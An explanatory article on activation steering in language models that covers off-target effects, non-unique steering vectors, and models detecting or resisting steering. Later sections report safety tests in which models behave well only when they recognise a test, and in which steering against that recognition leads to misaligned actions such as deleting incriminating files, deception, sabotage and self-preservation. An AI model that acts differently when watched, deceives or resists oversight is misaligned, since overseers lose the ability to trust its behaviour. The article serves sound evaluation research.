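Angles take little compute to calculate and can help researchers decide what to test first. Twenty attributes give 190 angles but 380 possible spillovers, because each pair needs testing in both directions. In Ong and colleagues' tests, cosines explained at most 19% of the variation in spillover, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. Choosing pairs by cosine is therefore better than testing them in random order, but many pairs with small cosines will still have substantial spillover. A researcher who can run only some of the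 tests should include a random sample of these pairs to estimate how much spillover small cosines would not reveal.

A geometric measure could replace some behavioural tests if it predicted the size and sign of spillover for attribute pairs not used to develop it. Researchers would have to show this separately for each model, steering method and range of strengths, because an intervention that is harmless at low strength can activate later computation at high strength. None of the studies here has shown this. Projection and orthogonality penalties are still worth trying to reduce spillover, but researchers would need to score the text to find out whether they worked.

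## What a passed test does not show about control of a model

Suppose a steering vector makes text more formal, and every other attribute that researchers scored stays within its margin. A developer might conclude that they can now control the model through formality. This conclusion needs four further premises:

1. The scored attributes include every change that matters.
2. The vector works through the model's own representation of formality.
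3. An effect that holds on average also holds for individual inputs.
4. The model doesn't react to the steering itself.

It also assumes that the result carries over to other kinds of prompt, which Goyal and Daumé's tests show it may not.

### Changes that nobody thought to measure

The attributes that steering could change are unlimited, and some important ones are hard to guess. *Section 4b*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering the model towards peaceful or relaxed emotions made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Someone who wanted a calmer tone would probably have scored politeness and length, and might not have thought to count destructive actions.

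Researchers can also look for changes without naming attributes in advance. The classifier test and MAUVE do this for finished texts. A finer method is to run the steered and unsteered models over the same text and compare their next-token probabilities at each position, for example with the Kullback-Leibler divergence

Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where p is the unsteered distribution and q the steered one. Someone then reads the passages where it is largest. If the unsteered model gives "may" a probability of 0.6 and "will" 0.4, and the steered model gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is 0.19. Many such positions would suggest that steering towards formality also makes claims sound more certain, even if certainty wasn't on anyone's list.

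A search like this suggests attributes to add to the test, but it doesn't show which differences matter, and much of what it finds will be the intended change. It also covers only the prompts tried. If a behaviour never occurs in n independent prompts, its rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 300 prompts that is 1%, or 10,000 cases in a million requests.

### Different vectors with similar effects

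Even if steering along a vector changes only formality, that vector need not be the direction the model uses to represent formality. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's outputs can't determine a unique steering vector. A small push αv changes the logits by about αJv, where the matrix J describes how each logit changes with each number in the activation. Some direction v₀ may have no effect on later layers, so that Jv₀ = 0. Adding any multiple of v₀ to v then leaves the steering effect unchanged, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

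A vector that passes every test of steering can still give wrong readings of the model's state. Suppose an activation has two numbers and only the first affects the output. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 1) to the activation then gives the same text. But the activation (1, −2) has a dot product of 1 with (1, 0) and −1 with (1, 1), so a monitor that used (1, 1) to read formality would get the sign wrong.

The proof relies on a linear approximation and assumes that the same directions have no effect whatever the prompt. In a real model, J changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one answer may affect another. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how interchangeable vectors are in practice.

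Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B towards five traits, including formality and truthfulness, and used classifiers to score the outputs for the steered trait. Over 100 prompts, adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 changed the scores by about 0.12 standard deviations on average in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Two random samples of 100 texts from the same source would differ by about 0.11, so these changes are close to what chance alone would produce.

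They also compared the usual difference in means with the direction in which the same activations varied most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the resulting scores differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations. The cosine of −0.54 was for sentiment in Llama, where the difference was only 0.19. If sentiment had a single direction, vectors pointing partly in opposite directions should have partly opposite effects. (Two vectors would also give similar scores if neither did much.)

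The equivalence is weaker in other cases. Over 50 perpendicular directions, the average difference was 0.24 for politeness in Llama, 0.27 for sentiment in Llama, and 0.29 for sentiment in Qwen, all above the paper's limit of 0.2. For truthfulness and agreeableness, it reached about 0.7 on prompts like those used to build the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifier scores. That explanation is hard to accept because the measure divides by the standard deviation, so extra variance should, if anything, make it smaller.

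A comparison of next-token logits, which needs no list of attributes, suggests larger differences. In Qwen, steering towards formality moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the distances were 113.1 and 118.2. The added vector had a smaller relative effect in Llama, where steering towards formality moved the logits by 119.1 and the added vector moved them by another 64.4.

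The paper counts these results as support for equivalence, because adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits by only 47–73% as much as replacing the steering vector with a random one. But the random vector is √2 times as far from the steering vector as the sum is. If all directions affected the logits equally, this extra distance alone would give 71%, and the five figures for Qwen lie between 67% and 73%. Logit distances can overstate differences in text, since adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability. Still, the perpendicular vectors in the classifier tests may have made little difference mainly because they were short, since a difference in mean activations is often much longer than 1.

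The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that quite different vectors can produce similar scores for the target trait. The classifiers didn't score the other traits, so two vectors that raise formality equally well may still affect those traits differently. Scoring more traits would rule out some of these vectors, but it wouldn't detect a direction that affects none of the scores.

### Opposite effects behind an average

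If steering raises a score by 2 on two thirds of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average effect is +1 and the steering looks successful. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that in many of its datasets, steering moved the score the wrong way on almost half the inputs, which it called anti-steerable. Much of the variation between inputs depended on how the question presented the answers, such as whether the desired answer was "Yes" or "No", so the vectors had partly captured a preference for certain answer words.

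Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked in the activations for the cause of unreliable steering. The experiments used Llama 2 7B and 36 datasets of two-choice questions about behaviours such as preferring a small reward now. For each question, Braun measured whether steering increased the difference between the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and the logit of the other answer. Steering decreased this difference for about a third of questions overall, and for 3% to 50% in individual datasets.

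Two properties of the examples used to build a steering vector predicted its reliability. One is how closely the activation difference within each pair aligns with the average difference. If these differences point in many directions, their average represents few of them well. The other is how far apart the two groups of activations lie along the steering direction, relative to the spread within each group. Both take little compute to check before steering, but a correlation across 36 datasets can't guarantee that any particular vector will work.

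Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. The cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, and no kind of prompt was clearly best on average. But vectors from different prompts often worked on different questions, and for some pairs of prompts the effects on individual questions were negatively correlated. Vectors that perform similarly on average can therefore perform very differently for a given user.

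Opposite changes in an off-target attribute can cancel out in the same way. A researcher can detect them by reporting the share of inputs whose off-target change exceeds the margin in either direction, and comparing it with the share found between two unsteered outputs for the same input.

Results also vary between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, while the original studies had used only a handful. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

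### Models that notice or resist steering

If a model can detect steering, its behaviour may partly be a reaction to the intervention. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested for detection by adding vectors for 500 concepts, such as bread or justice, to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. At a moderate strength, the model reported an injected thought in 10.8% of cases with a vector and in none without. Removing the model's refusal direction raised the rates to 63.8% with a vector and 7.3% without, probably because training had taught the model to deny having thoughts.

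A simpler explanation would be that the vectors push the model towards answering "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this problem in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the question about injected thoughts with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. In Gemma, however, a vector and its opposite both triggered detection in 23.3% of the tested pairs of easily detected concepts. A single "yes" direction can't explain that, because the opposite vector should make "yes" less likely.

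In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed an earlier exchange, then removed the vector and asked the model whether it had detected the steering. The exchange was fixed, so the model couldn't infer the steering from having written strange text. Without further information, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after steering and 0.2% without it. When the model was given a document explaining how a model might detect such changes, the probabilities were 39.9% and 0.8%. Steering hardly changed answers to simple factual questions, but it shifted answers to questions with common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Some of the increase in "yes" may therefore come from general uncertainty.

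Training makes models much more reliable at detecting that they are being steered. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report steering, and the best detected 95.5% of vectors for new concepts, with no false alarms on unsteered inputs. But in the model they examined for generalisation across steering methods, detection was near zero when a method produced vectors with directions very different from those used in training.

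Detecting the steering didn't help the models resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the steering succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often than it had before they were trained to detect it. One reason is that strong steering often made the original models incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

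Some models do recover without such training. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question. When asked how to calculate probabilities while being steered towards body positions, Llama 3.3 70B started writing about standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and began again with a mostly relevant answer. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, compared with under 1% for the smaller models. Telling it to stop if it noticed itself going off-topic raised this to 14.8%. There were no restarts in 7,892 unsteered responses.

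When a steered model restarts its answer, it is largely reacting to the text already written, since an unsteered model given an off-topic opening also corrects itself. But after a natural restart, steered answers stayed on topic more than relevant text alone could explain. In a specificity test, steering can therefore change an answer's length and structure by provoking a correction. The correction can also make the effect on the target attribute weaker later in the answer than near its beginning. A vector for formality gives the model less to correct than one for body positions, so restarts may be much less common in ordinary uses.

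### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

Developers sometimes base a conclusion about safety on the specificity of a steering vector. A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, in which case good results would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. To check this, developers steer against the model's representation of being tested and see whether it behaves worse.

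Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes such an experiment. The main test used 100 prompts that gave the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. Without steering, the model mentioned being tested in over 80% of cases and never took the bad action. Anthropic then steered the model away from two kinds of vector. Some were sparse-autoencoder features related to tests or suspicious content, and others were contrastive vectors computed from opposing descriptions of the situation, such as undergoing testing versus having a conversation.

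Every vector made the model mention tests less often. The model took misaligned actions in 8–9% of cases with the most effective vectors and in 0–5% with most of the others. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in about 11% of cases without steering. A rise from 0 to 5 in 100 isn't quite significant at the 5% level, so each of the smaller effects is weak evidence on its own. The rate rose from zero to a few percent on a test about sabotaging research and stayed at zero on one about financial crimes.

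The controls were ten random features from the same autoencoder, with the same length as the chosen features. They produced no misaligned actions, which is evidence against the idea that any steering vector of that length would cause them. But Anthropic didn't standardise the lengths of the contrastive vectors, so the controls don't match those vectors in length. It also chose steering strengths that made the effects large without much damage, and excluded garbled transcripts from the analysis.

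If a vector changes more than the model's recognition of a test, the model could behave worse for other reasons. Anthropic thinks its vectors are unlikely to also carry information about ethics, because the contrastive descriptions mention neither good nor bad behaviour. It also says that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without first reasoning about it in writing, which is unusual for misaligned actions in unsteered transcripts. The results for calm emotions in Mythos Preview, where less deliberation also went with more destructive actions, make this explanation more plausible.

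Random features are a weak control for such side effects. A contrastive vector reflects a real difference between texts, so it probably affects more of the model's later computation than a random feature does. A closer control is a contrastive vector built the same way from unrelated texts. gentic.news reports that a team at the UK AI Security Institute tried this on the open model GLM-5, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. The unrelated vectors changed its behaviour as much as those for evaluation awareness. This doesn't refute Anthropic's result on a different model, but Anthropic's random features couldn't have revealed this problem.

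Steering can also make a model mention tests less without making it recognise them less. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that whether a model represents that it is being tested, whether it says so, and whether it acts on it are related but separate questions.

Anthropic used the method again for Claude Opus 4.7 and reported in the system card that pushing against three contrastive vectors increased deception and important omissions slightly more than in earlier models, though the effect was still modest. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

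### When an imperfect intervention is still informative

No intervention is perfectly specific, but a result is still evidence as long as side effects alone would be much less likely to produce it. Suppose that steering would worsen behaviour in 80% of models that behave well only because they recognise tests, and in 20% of other models through side effects. Worse behaviour then multiplies by 4 the odds that a model behaved well only because it recognised the test. If side effects would worsen behaviour in 70% of other models, it multiplies the odds by only 1.14. Contrastive vectors from unrelated texts help to estimate how often side effects worsen behaviour.

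If the side effects of steering tend to make behaviour worse, good behaviour under steering is stronger evidence than bad behaviour. The zero result for financial crimes is reassuring for this reason, but only if steering reduced the model's recognition of the test. The model had mentioned being tested in just 10% of those cases, so there may have been little recognition to suppress.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had a similar difficulty with a 49-billion-parameter Llama Nemotron model. Suppressing evaluation awareness left the model's self-preservation score nearly unchanged, but only 0.8% of its unsteered reasoning had contained words associated with awareness. Steering towards awareness raised that figure to 5.2% and lowered the self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%. The null result is more informative because steering in the opposite direction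 did change behaviour, though this doesn't show that awareness caused the change.

The most direct check is to try the method on a model whose response to tests is known. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model trained to output a particular marker when it takes a prompt to be a test. Stating in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero on every dataset. Stating that the model was deployed worked much less well, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested. The steering vectors also worked less well than the prompts. If a vector fails to remove the marker from such a model, another model's good behaviour under the same kind of steering is weak evidence that it would behave well outside tests.
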